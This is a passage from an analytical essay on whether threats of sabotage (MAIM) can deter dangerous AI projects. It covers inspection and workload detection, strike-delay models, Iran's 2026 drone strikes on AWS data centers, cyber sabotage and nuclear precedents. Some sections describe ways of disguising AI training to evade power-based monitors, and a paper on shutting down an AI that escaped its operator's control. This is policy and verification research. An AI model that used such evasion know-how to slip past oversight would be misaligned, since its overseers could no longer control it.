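Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few dangerous projects. Waiting for a second alarm helps almost as much, but it takes time and works only if the two sources don't make mistakes for the same reason.

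A factor of 6.75 may not deter a frightened government. If its leaders think that a rival's superintelligence would mean the end of their state, the consequences of almost any attack will seem minor by comparison. They might well attack on a 30% chance of being right, and seven in ten of their targets would then be harmless. Arnold fears that each side would then feel pressure to strike first.

False alarms also weaken the threat as a deterrent. In the original example, a project that crosses the line has a 40% chance of being stopped, and one that stays behind it has a 5% chance. If the false-alarm rate rose to 50%, the second project's risk would rise to 25%, and its owners would gain much less by holding back.

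### Whether a vague red line can deter

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never specified how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Laws also influence what people do despite relying on vague words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja admit that some lines are too vague to be useful, such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most tasks). They count on continuing talks to clarify the lines, and on mild early attacks if the talks fail.

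The power grid is an imperfect comparison because everyone would notice a blackout, even though nobody knows how large it would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation. With automated research, states may be unsure both where the threshold for an attack is and whether anyone has crossed it. Not knowing the threshold can make a rival cautious, but the chance of crossing it undetected may encourage the rival to go ahead.

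An early attack also makes a poor warning if the victim's engineers mistake it for a software fault. The lower steps of the escalation ladder are covert, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are so unpredictable, even without bugs, that many cyberattacks could pass unnoticed. The attacker could admit responsibility in private, but would then give up some of the deniability that made covert sabotage seem safe.

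### The circularity objection

Inspections would settle many of these doubts, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help bring about such inspections. A state that can credibly threaten a rival's data centers can demand access to inspect them.

Abecassis objects that this is circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a rival for crossing a red line unless it can tell when the rival has crossed it. If only inspections can reveal that, the state needs inspections before it can make the threat meant to secure them. The only way out he sees is for the state to threaten things it can find without inspections, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. He knows of no precedent for this and expects states to resist such blackmail. He would also want close scrutiny of anything a rival disclosed under that pressure.

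The problem is less circular than it sounds, because credibility comes in degrees. Spies can provide some information, and as the false-alarm example shows, a frightened state might attack on weak evidence. A government with a harmless project then has a reason to invite inspectors, because it could lose the project to a mistaken attack. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that states won't rush into verification without a strong cause, and that deterrence provides one. However, this depends on the rival believing that the other side would attack on weak evidence, so the most dangerous period would come before the first inspection. A government with something to hide, which is the one inspectors most need to visit, would also still have a reason to stall.

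### Telling dangerous projects from consumer services

Hendrycks and colleagues want any attack to spare data centers that only run consumer AI services, but an attacker can't identify those from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, let alone show what the chips inside are doing.

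Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, though the two looked identical from the outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell them apart using physical measurements that both sides' experts trusted. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will turn out to be harmful.

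Inspectors may be able to tell what kind of work a chip is doing, because training draws power in a different pattern from inference, which is running a finished model for its users. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. They then disguised training as inference in four ways. A hardened version of the detector, which had not been trained on the disguise being tested, still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four.

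A meter that measures a whole data center is easier to fool. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes five kinds of work that involve no training but draw power in a similar rhythm. Three detection methods each mistook every kind for training at least 97% of the time. One of the five was ordinary inference with requests arriving at regular intervals, so an innocent service could plausibly set off the alarm. Two of the methods also detected some real training only 59% and 47% of the time. A closer probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a decoy can carry out the distinctive steps of training and then discard the result.

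*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines another likely trick, using recordings in which short bursts of training are hidden in a service the operator has declared. But even a perfect training detector would miss much of what MAIM is supposed to prevent. Thousands of AI agents that write code and plan experiments are mostly doing inference, as a commercial coding assistant does. To tell whether they were building their own successor, an inspector would need to know what they were working on.

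### Finding undeclared sites

Inspectors can check only the sites they know about. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared data centers easily, which is probably true of the biggest. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, data centers start to look like other buildings, and there are far more buildings to check. A state could in principle spread 100,000 H100s over a dozen such sites, though chips at different sites would communicate more slowly.

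Public records are too incomplete to rule out large numbers of hidden chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has located the data centers housing just 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but small sites would be harder for them to find too.

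If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center, they would need to hunt for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. Once China had a complete chip supply chain of its own, tracking would become much harder without Beijing's cooperation. That supply chain would therefore weaken the leverage of export controls and also make it harder to find targets for sabotage.

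A determined state could also hide a large site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater facility could house a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, but only under demanding conditions. Satellites would have a good chance of spotting construction. Once the facility was running, its heat would be visible only in very shallow or calm water, and searchers would have to listen for the facility with underwater microphones or watch for maintenance crews. A state could repair an underground site more easily and pass off the digging as mining, though the finished site might be easier to detect than an underwater one.

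### Inspecting without stealing secrets

Any inspector who can confirm that a project is harmless will probably learn something valuable about it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later war. The problem is worse under MAIM because the inspectors' own government has threatened to sabotage the site, and a tour of the power and cooling systems would help it plan the sabotage.

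Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, an idea they call "speculative but increasingly plausible". The systems would read a facility's code and commands on site and report only whether it complied, whereas a human inspector might learn or leak much more. Each government would first have to trust software that the other might have tampered with. Daley mentions chips that could use cryptography to prove how much computing they had done without revealing the details, but this proof would show the size of a training run and not its purpose.

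Much of the physical inspection is more familiar. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests cameras in data centers, records from equipment suppliers, and checks of building plans for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does such checks at nuclear sites. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones.

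As of late 2026, the closest thing to an inspection of automated research is the work Anthropic has allowed METR to do. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. But although Anthropic had invited METR, it still redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. It would be unlikely to show more to inspectors from the Chinese government.

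### The test-ban dispute of 1963

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would need to inspect some of the places where tremors were detected. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and, as Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. Every extra visit also gave the visitors another chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about procedures and treaty language as well, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspections.

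Such a quota would also matter for AI. If a state had 100 rival projects to watch, the error rates in the earlier example would give it 13 or 14 alarms. It could check about half of them with seven inspections, and less than a quarter with three. Better instruments would reduce the number of alarms, but Daley warns that they can also make agreement harder. Software that extracts more evidence of cheating from inspection data will also extract more of the host's secrets. If the host then restricts access, opponents of the agreement in the inspecting state can point to the remaining doubt and demand more inspections.

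Washington and Beijing might settle for an agreement that covers only what they can check, as the negotiators of the 1963 test ban did. Daley's example is an agreement to declare training runs above a certain size in advance. It would probably leave out automated research inside a company, which would be hard to check, as underground tests were in 1963. The nuclear powers could tolerate that gap because one more underground test was unlikely to decide the Cold War, but MAIM assumes that a single undetected AI project could be decisive.

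That assumption also makes an agreement harder to reach. Daley thinks that two states might warn each other about their training runs if neither expected a small lead to last, but that a state expecting a lasting advantage would have little reason to. A leading state with that expectation would probably accept inspections only if it feared sabotage more than it valued secrecy, and its fear would depend on how badly an attack could set it back.

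## How much damage to computing would slow a project

The owner of a wrecked data center can build another one, so sabotage stops a project for good only if the owner gives up or can't get new chips. Otherwise it delays the project, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the owner replaces the lost compute and how well it uses what is left.

### Replacing destroyed chips

Suppose a country's stock of compute doubles every nine months, roughly the recent pace of growth in AI chip sales, and an attack destroys 90% of it in one day without affecting deliveries of new chips. If the stock was 1 before the attack, it would have grown to 2^(t/9) after t months of peace. The attack takes 0.9 off that, so the country has

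2^(t/9) − 0.9

The country's computing stock returns to its pre-attack level of 1 after about 8 months. Without the attack, the stock would have doubled three times after 27 months, reaching 8, but it is 7.1 instead. The country is then about a month and a half behind, because it would have reached 7.1 that much sooner without the attack.

If the attack also cuts deliveries by 90%, the country will from then on have a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have had. A stock that doubles every nine months takes 30 months to grow tenfold, so the country stays 30 months behind until deliveries recover.

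The table shows how many months behind the country would be under these and two other attacks.

| What the country loses | Right after the attack | 9 months later | 18 months later | 27 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of chips in use | 30 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% of chips in use, half of later deliveries | 30 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| 90% of chips in use, 90% of later deliveries | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
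| 90% of later deliveries only | 0 | 8 | 15 | 20 |

Destroying data centers does the most harm at first, whereas the harm from cutting off new chips starts small and grows. A state that expects its rival to finish within weeks would therefore gain almost nothing from attacking chip factories. If it attacked years ahead, destroying data centers alone would gain it little. One premise in Delaney's estimate of MAIM's chances was that attacks would delay AI development by at least six months. In this example, a country that lost 90% of its chips but still received every delivery of new ones would be less than six months behind after about a year.

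The calculation understates the delay to the sabotaged country, because it ignores the computing the country missed while catching up. If progress depends on all the computing a project has ever done, the gap after 27 months is about three and a half months instead of one and a half.

Better algorithms also make up for lost chips. A RAND report found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, a country left with a tenth of its compute and no new chips could match its old results in about 27 months. It would probably take longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and the attack would have destroyed most of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that these gains, along with better methods for training across many sites, will eventually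 let developers push past today's frontier without big data centers. They conclude that deterrence can slow AI progress for a while but is unlikely to stop it permanently.

While China relies on imported chips and memory, an attack on its data centers would do lasting damage because foreign governments could withhold replacements. Once China had its own supply chain, the threat of sabotage would become harder to carry out, just when other states needed it to replace export controls.

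### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 applies more realistic inputs to the same problem. It estimates how long strikes would delay a country from training an AI system of a given size. The model measures size in "effective compute", which is physical compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A new algorithm that needs half as many chips to reach the same result doubles effective compute. The target sizes, including one for superintelligence, come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

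The modeller took the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean, and the American share and the spread of chips across sites from Epoch AI data. The model gives China 9% of the world's compute at the time of the attack, less than current estimates of about 14%, because the modeller assumed that legal imports, smuggling and foreign rentals would shrink. Destroying chips also slows the search for better algorithms, since researchers need chips for experiments and increasingly for running AI researchers.

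The modeller then varied how much compute an attack destroys, whether it also hits the chip supply chain, whether the attacks continue, and whether the victim pools its surviving compute. The scenarios come in three sizes.

In the minimal scenarios, the attacker hits either the largest data centers or the supply chain. Destroying between 50% and 90% of a country's compute barely changed when it reached superintelligence, because each year brings more new compute than the last. The longest delay from attacking the supply chain was almost ten times as long as the longest from hitting data centers. There are perhaps ten leading factories for making and packaging AI chips, and the modeller estimates that losing them would probably cut future compute by more than 90% for years. But attacking the supply chain worked only early on, because by the time the country had powerful AI, it already had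 most of the chips it needed.

The medium scenarios combine the two. Combining them barely increased the longest delay, but the attack stayed effective for longer because a country that has lost its existing chips depends more on new ones.

In the maximal scenarios, the attacker first destroys 90% of the compute, then 90% of the new compute that comes online each month. This causes much longer delays than a single attack. The attacker would have to bomb another country continuously, perhaps for years, which is closer to fighting a war than to sabotaging a project.

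An attack in the last year of development delayed superintelligence by no more than three years in any scenario. Across all strikes, the modeller roughly estimates a delay of one to five years. To cause a delay of several years, an attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power. A single target can contain several buildings.

An early attack has to hit fewer targets and does more damage to chip supply, but at that stage a government has little evidence that a rival's project is dangerous. By the time the evidence is convincing, the most effective kind of attack no longer works. A government that waited for fully automated research, the red line discussed earlier, would probably wait too long to gain much from attacking factories.

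A strike would also be harder for China than for the United States. China would have to destroy many more targets, using armed forces that are less able to fight far from home. Attacking factories in Taiwan would also hurt China itself, because it still gets many of its best chips from there, legally or otherwise. The modeller considers a Chinese first strike almost infeasible. This is a problem for MAIM, because China is behind and so has more reason than the United States to want a delay.

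### Pooling the chips that survive

A country under attack could seize its remaining chips and give them all to its best AI project. In the strike model, the leading company gets 90% of the surviving compute and 90% of all new compute, and uses all of it for research. This almost cancelled the effect of the attack in the medium scenario.

As a rough example, suppose the leading company owns a quarter of the country's compute before the attack. In the model, companies at first use 37% of their compute to serve customers, which leaves 63% for research, or about 16% of the national total for this company. The attack then destroys 90% of all the country's compute. If the government gives the company nine-tenths of what remains, research gets 9% of the old national total, so the project has lost only about 43% of its compute. In the earlier example, that would put the project about 7 months behind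 right after the attack, instead of 30.

A weaker attack could speed the project up. If it destroyed only half the country's compute, pooling the rest would leave the company with 45% of the country's original compute for research, almost three times what it had before. The modeller gives the example of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that is meant to slow American AI but frightens Washington into pooling its chips.

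But pooling works as a reserve only if the country hasn't already done it. A government that took superintelligence seriously enough to expect an attack might already have given its best project most of the chips. The same attack would then cut the project's compute by the full 90%. Pooling would also take chips away from every other business that depends on AI, which a government might find hard to sustain for long.

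### How much the model depends on its assumptions

The model's most important assumption is that the victim would spend whatever it takes to keep to its original building schedule. The modeller admits that investors and insurers would be reluctant to put billions of dollars into buildings that someone might bomb, so private construction would slow. A government could pay instead, and might well take an attack as a sign that the buildings are worth replacing. But the model only shows what a determined country could do, and a two-year delay might be enough to change a government's mind.

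The results also depend on the model's assumption that software improves very quickly near the end, as AI systems speed up AI research. Even a project with few chips then soon makes up for the shortage with better algorithms. If progress instead continues to depend mainly on bigger training runs, losing chips could cause longer delays.

The model covers only attacks on chips and chip factories. A state might also attack power plants or try to corrupt the software, but the modeller says nobody knows how well such milder attacks would work.

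The precise numbers are therefore not very reliable. The ranking of the attacks is more reliable, because it follows from the growth in chip supply and holds even in a calculation that uses no forecasts of superintelligence. Destroying data centers once has little lasting effect unless something also stops the owner from replacing the chips.

A delay might also be hard to use well. The modeller points out that a state which had just survived an attack would probably move its AI projects into protected military sites and look for ways to defeat the attacker. It would have little patience for spending the extra time on safety.

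### Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers

Until 2026 nobody had good evidence of how an air attack affects a large commercial data center. On 1 March 2026, early in its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed drones. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia of the British defence think tank RUSI, but Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target.

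Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region. AWS reported structural damage, a loss of power and further damage from the water used to put out fires. Kahn notes that data centers' fences, cameras and guards are meant to keep out intruders on the ground and do nothing against drones, and that much of the cooling and power equipment stands in the open.

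Recovery was slow. On 15 September, more than six months later, AWS told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE availability zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). An availability zone is a group of data centers with its own power and network connections, and AWS encourages customers to keep data in more than one so that a local accident can't destroy every copy. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones at once, which was more than this system could withstand (InfoQ, 2026, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*). AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for reopening.

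The buildings were out of action for half a year or more, but most customers had recovered long before that. They used backups, or copied data they could still reach, and carried on in AWS data centers in other countries.

An AI developer could copy its work just as easily, because a trained model is a set of files. A sensible company would keep copies in several places. Finding other chips to run the model on would be harder. A bank needs a small part of a cloud company's capacity, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of AI chips connected together, and few sites have that many to spare. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. An attack on a major training site could therefore do more harm to its owner than the loss of a whole region did to Amazon's customers.

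The long recovery is also weak evidence of how fast a superpower could rebuild. Amazon had little reason to hurry back to a war zone. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site months after the first attack, and that Iranian state media said the site had been "destroyed". A government that regarded a data center as essential to its survival would spend more and take more risks to rebuild it, and would defend it better. The UAE and Bahrain lie just across the Gulf from Iran, whereas many American and Chinese data centers are deep inside the territory of nuclear powers.

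Iran may not have been trying to slow anyone's AI research. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, to affect or learn about military computing, and to disrupt daily life. It thinks Iran probably didn't know whether the data centers did any work for the American or Israeli armed forces.

The attacks could still have slowed the growth of compute in the Gulf by frightening investors. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but by September 2026 it had not signed a lease, Tom's Hardware reports. But the plan dates from May 2025, so OpenAI had already gone nine months without signing when the war began. Amazon stuck to its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and had just announced another $6 billion data center campus in Louisiana. Amazon's new construction elsewhere probably outweighed the loss quickly, which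 is consistent with the replacement calculation.

### Cutting off electricity

Attacking a data center's power supply could stop its work without destroying the chips, but large data centers usually have their own generators or batteries. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their connection to the grid.

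Their paper, published by Brown University in October 2026, is about a different problem, which is how US authorities could shut down an AI system on American soil that had escaped its operator's control. The responses they describe escalate from monitoring to cutting off electricity, which they rank last because it is the costliest and least precise. They conclude that officials could not legally cut the power fast enough. A foreign attacker wouldn't care about American law, but would still have to deal with the backup generators that can keep a data center running without grid power.

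Backup power lasts only as long as the fuel or batteries do, so a long power cut could still stop a data center. But developers regularly save the state of a training run and can continue from the last saved copy when the electricity comes back, so a month-long power cut would delay the project by only about a month. To cause a long delay, the attacker would have to damage equipment that takes a long time to replace, or keep attacking the repairs.

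Colgan and colleagues also explain why an attack has to come before training ends. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it, so many more sites can do it, and those sites are smaller and harder to find. If an attacker destroyed the training site a week after the run finished, the owner would find it harder to build the next model, but could still copy the finished one to dozens of other data centers and use it, perhaps to design its successor.

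### Cyber sabotage

MAIM's supporters would prefer cyberattacks to missiles. A cyberattack on an AI project could cause obvious damage, such as breaking the equipment that cools the chips, or it could quietly make the research go wrong.

Obvious damage usually doesn't last. The effects of past cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure have tended to be temporary, and each attack gives defenders a chance to find and fix the weakness that let the attacker in. An attacker who wanted a delay of years would need a steady supply of new weaknesses. The strike model's author expects that after a few such attacks, AI companies would disconnect their most important computers from the internet and vet their staff more carefully.

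Covert sabotage could delay a project longer than a crash would. If a training run crashes, engineers lose only the work done since the last saved copy. If someone corrupts the run for three months before anyone notices, the engineers may lose all three months of work and may distrust earlier results as well. The delay is roughly the time the sabotage goes unnoticed plus the time needed to find the cause. An attacker who wanted to delay a project by a year would have to fool its researchers for most of that year, even though they test their models constantly.

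Someone has tried to spoil scientific computing in this way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter a report by security researchers at SentinelLABS on software called fast16. It dates from five years before Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. SentinelLABS found that fast16 could secretly degrade certain kinds of scientific calculation, and so slow a research programme or weaken what engineers built from the results. This shows that a capable attacker thought the method worth developing about two decades ago, but not how much time, if any, the victims lost.

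AI is making hacking easier for both sides. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, warned in 2026 that better AI hacking tools could give attackers an advantage, and proposed giving defenders first access to new tools. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think that large advances in either attack or defence could change the balance. In 2025, they thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

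AI developers may be better placed to defend themselves than most targets. An AI company can use its newest model to search its own code for weaknesses before releasing the model. The states with the most reason to sabotage a leading project are behind in AI, so their hacking tools may be worse than the tools protecting their target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect AI to improve surveillance so much that covert sabotage could become infeasible. But a project that hands its research to thousands of AI agents has much more code than its staff can read, which gives an intruder more places to hide a fault. A lagging state can also buy or steal good tools, and it needs only one weakness the defenders have missed.

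Theft could also substitute for sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state that steals its rival's best model can stay close behind even if its own industry can't keep up. That would narrow the leader's advantage without delaying anyone. But it would create another copy of a dangerous system, so it would not help a state that mainly feared losing control of AI.

Cyberattacks seem able to delay a project by weeks or months, and repeated attacks might delay it longer. There is no public evidence that they could hold back a well-defended project for years, which weakens the milder steps of the escalation ladder.

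### Hardening

A state that expects attacks can harden its data centers by burying them, spreading the chips over more sites, installing air defenses, or cutting the computers off from outside networks.

These defences each have drawbacks. Underground sites are difficult to cool, according to the MAIM paper, though Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE has been considering them since the Iranian attacks. Spreading a project over many sites gives an attacker more targets to find and destroy, but it slows training. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council under President Biden, suggested that companies building in the Middle East might need missile defence for their data centers. Interceptors are expensive, though, and other sites need them too.

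Protection against hackers is no easier. Security experts call the level of security needed to withstand the most capable states "SL5", and *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks's 2025 post about MAIM, describes reaching it as daunting. It would raise spending and also slow researchers down, because they would face strict limits on who could use which machines.

We can use the earlier example to estimate the delay these costs would cause. Suppose hardening makes each unit of compute 50% more expensive and the project's budget stays the same. The project can then buy only two-thirds as many chips. If its compute would otherwise double every nine months, it falls about 5 months behind and remains that far behind. If hardening doubles the cost of compute, the project falls 9 months behind.

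By comparison, the attack that destroyed 90% of the chips but didn't affect deliveries left the country only a month and a half behind after 27 months. So a project with a secure supply of chips might do better to leave most of its data centers exposed and rebuild them if it had to. Hardening makes more sense for things that are slow to replace, such as chip factories, and for the site of a final training run, where losing 8 months could mean losing the race. A state might therefore harden only a few important sites, which would delay it by much less than 5 months.

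This also gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the threat of sabotage slows a project by making it spend on hardening. But a government won't spend more on hardening than it expects to lose from attacks, so the threat of small delays will slow a project only slightly.

Hardening takes time and is difficult to hide, so a rival that saw it under way might attack before it was finished. A state could also try to protect exposed sites by threatening to retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the United States lacks a clear strategy of this kind, and suggests committing in advance to sanctions and diplomatic penalties for attacks on American AI infrastructure. Those penalties might discourage a state that wanted a small advantage, but they would matter much less to one that believed a rival's data center was about to produce a superintelligence.

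## What attacks on nuclear programmes show

Iran probably didn't attack Amazon's data centers to stop an AI project, and no government has openly attacked a data center for that reason. People who argue about sabotage therefore turn to nuclear history. Yudkowsky cites Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that states have attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941 and have seriously considered many other attacks.

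A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and attackers have tried to stop the production of both. Reactors produce plutonium as they run. Enrichment raises the share of the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges.

### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor that became known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first tried sabotage, and in April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a French plant that damaged the reactor's core before delivery. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it had started operating.

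In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), Reiter disputes the common belief that the raid on Osiraq prevented an Iraqi bomb. Many people credit the raid because Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Reiter argues that the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium, and he collects estimates of how much it could have made. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

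| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make enough for one bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| US Congressional Research Service | not given | 10 to 30 years |

The attacker's estimate was eight times the CIA's. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. Iraq would have had to hide this work from French technicians who were at the site every day, and France could have cut off the fuel as soon as anyone noticed.

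After the raid on Osirak, Saddam brought back a leading physicist he had imprisoned and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it worked on enriching uranium elsewhere. The physicist later estimated that Iraq's centrifuges would have been ready by 1993 or 1994 if the Gulf War had not interrupted the work.

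Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the raid's best defender, argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was harder. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the raid did push Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter thinks Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, though his source is a former Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggerating.

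The raid probably doesn't explain all of the programme's growth, since Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran. But it is hard to show that Israel gained much time. Reiter thinks Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 even without the raid, because its scientists had yet to solve several problems in building the weapon itself.

### Syria, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister had first asked George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or public justification. But few leaders condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

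Nobody has found evidence that Syria started another reactor after Israel bombed its first in 2007, which makes that strike the strongest example in favour of preventive attack. It was also an unusually easy case, because Syria's whole effort depended on a single site and a foreign supplier. Civil war broke out in 2011, so it is impossible to know whether Syria would eventually have tried again.

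### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It became public in 2010 and remains the best-known cyberattack that destroyed equipment. MIRI says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

If a plant loses 11% of its centrifuges and its output falls in proportion, a year's work takes about thirteen and a half months. Iran's actual delay may have been longer because its engineers also had to find the cause, but Iran replaced machines and continued enriching uranium.

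In the MIRI essay, Abecassis expects that a similar attack on AI chips would at most slow a project down. Data centers use different kinds of hardware and belong to different organisations, so one piece of malware would be hard to spread to all of them, and operators who noticed it could turn off the power.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined by striking the nuclear complexes at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. Before the attacks, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to a Reuters report in ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

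The strikes therefore added about six months to the estimated time Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. If Iran waits a year before trying, it will still need the extra six months, unless it has rebuilt in the meantime.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In early May, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported that two months of war had not changed the estimate. The Americans had mostly attacked conventional forces, and some analysts thought few major nuclear targets remained that could be safely destroyed. The estimate may understate what the attacks achieved, because Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that knowledge can't be bombed but "know-how certainly can be destroyed", and he thinks the killings make it less certain that an Iranian bomb would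 work.

Most of Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the strikes. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Enriching that to the 90% used in weapons would take little more work and yield enough for about ten bombs. According to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security thinks 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan, with the rest at Fordow and Natanz. Iran keeps most of the uranium in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which workers could move without large vehicles if they could get into the tunnels.

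The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not verified Iran's since the June 2025 strikes.

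Bermudez found more building work at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground Iranian nuclear site, than at any earlier time (*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026). US officials think Iran plans to shelter its nuclear programme there, according to *US Assessment* (Israel National News, 2026).

An essay in Lawfare judged the June 2025 strikes more favourably, crediting them with setting the programme back and apparently calming the conflict, and suggesting that they might discourage other countries from seeking a bomb. The calm lasted eight months before the second war began. *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that by late August 2026 the war was draining American weapons stocks and political support, and that Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran still had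 no known nuclear weapon, but the attackers could no longer be sure how close it was to having one.

### The attack on China that Washington decided against

In the early 1960s John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. Fuhrmann writes that officials discussed sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants, and using tactical nuclear weapons. They decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too serious. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

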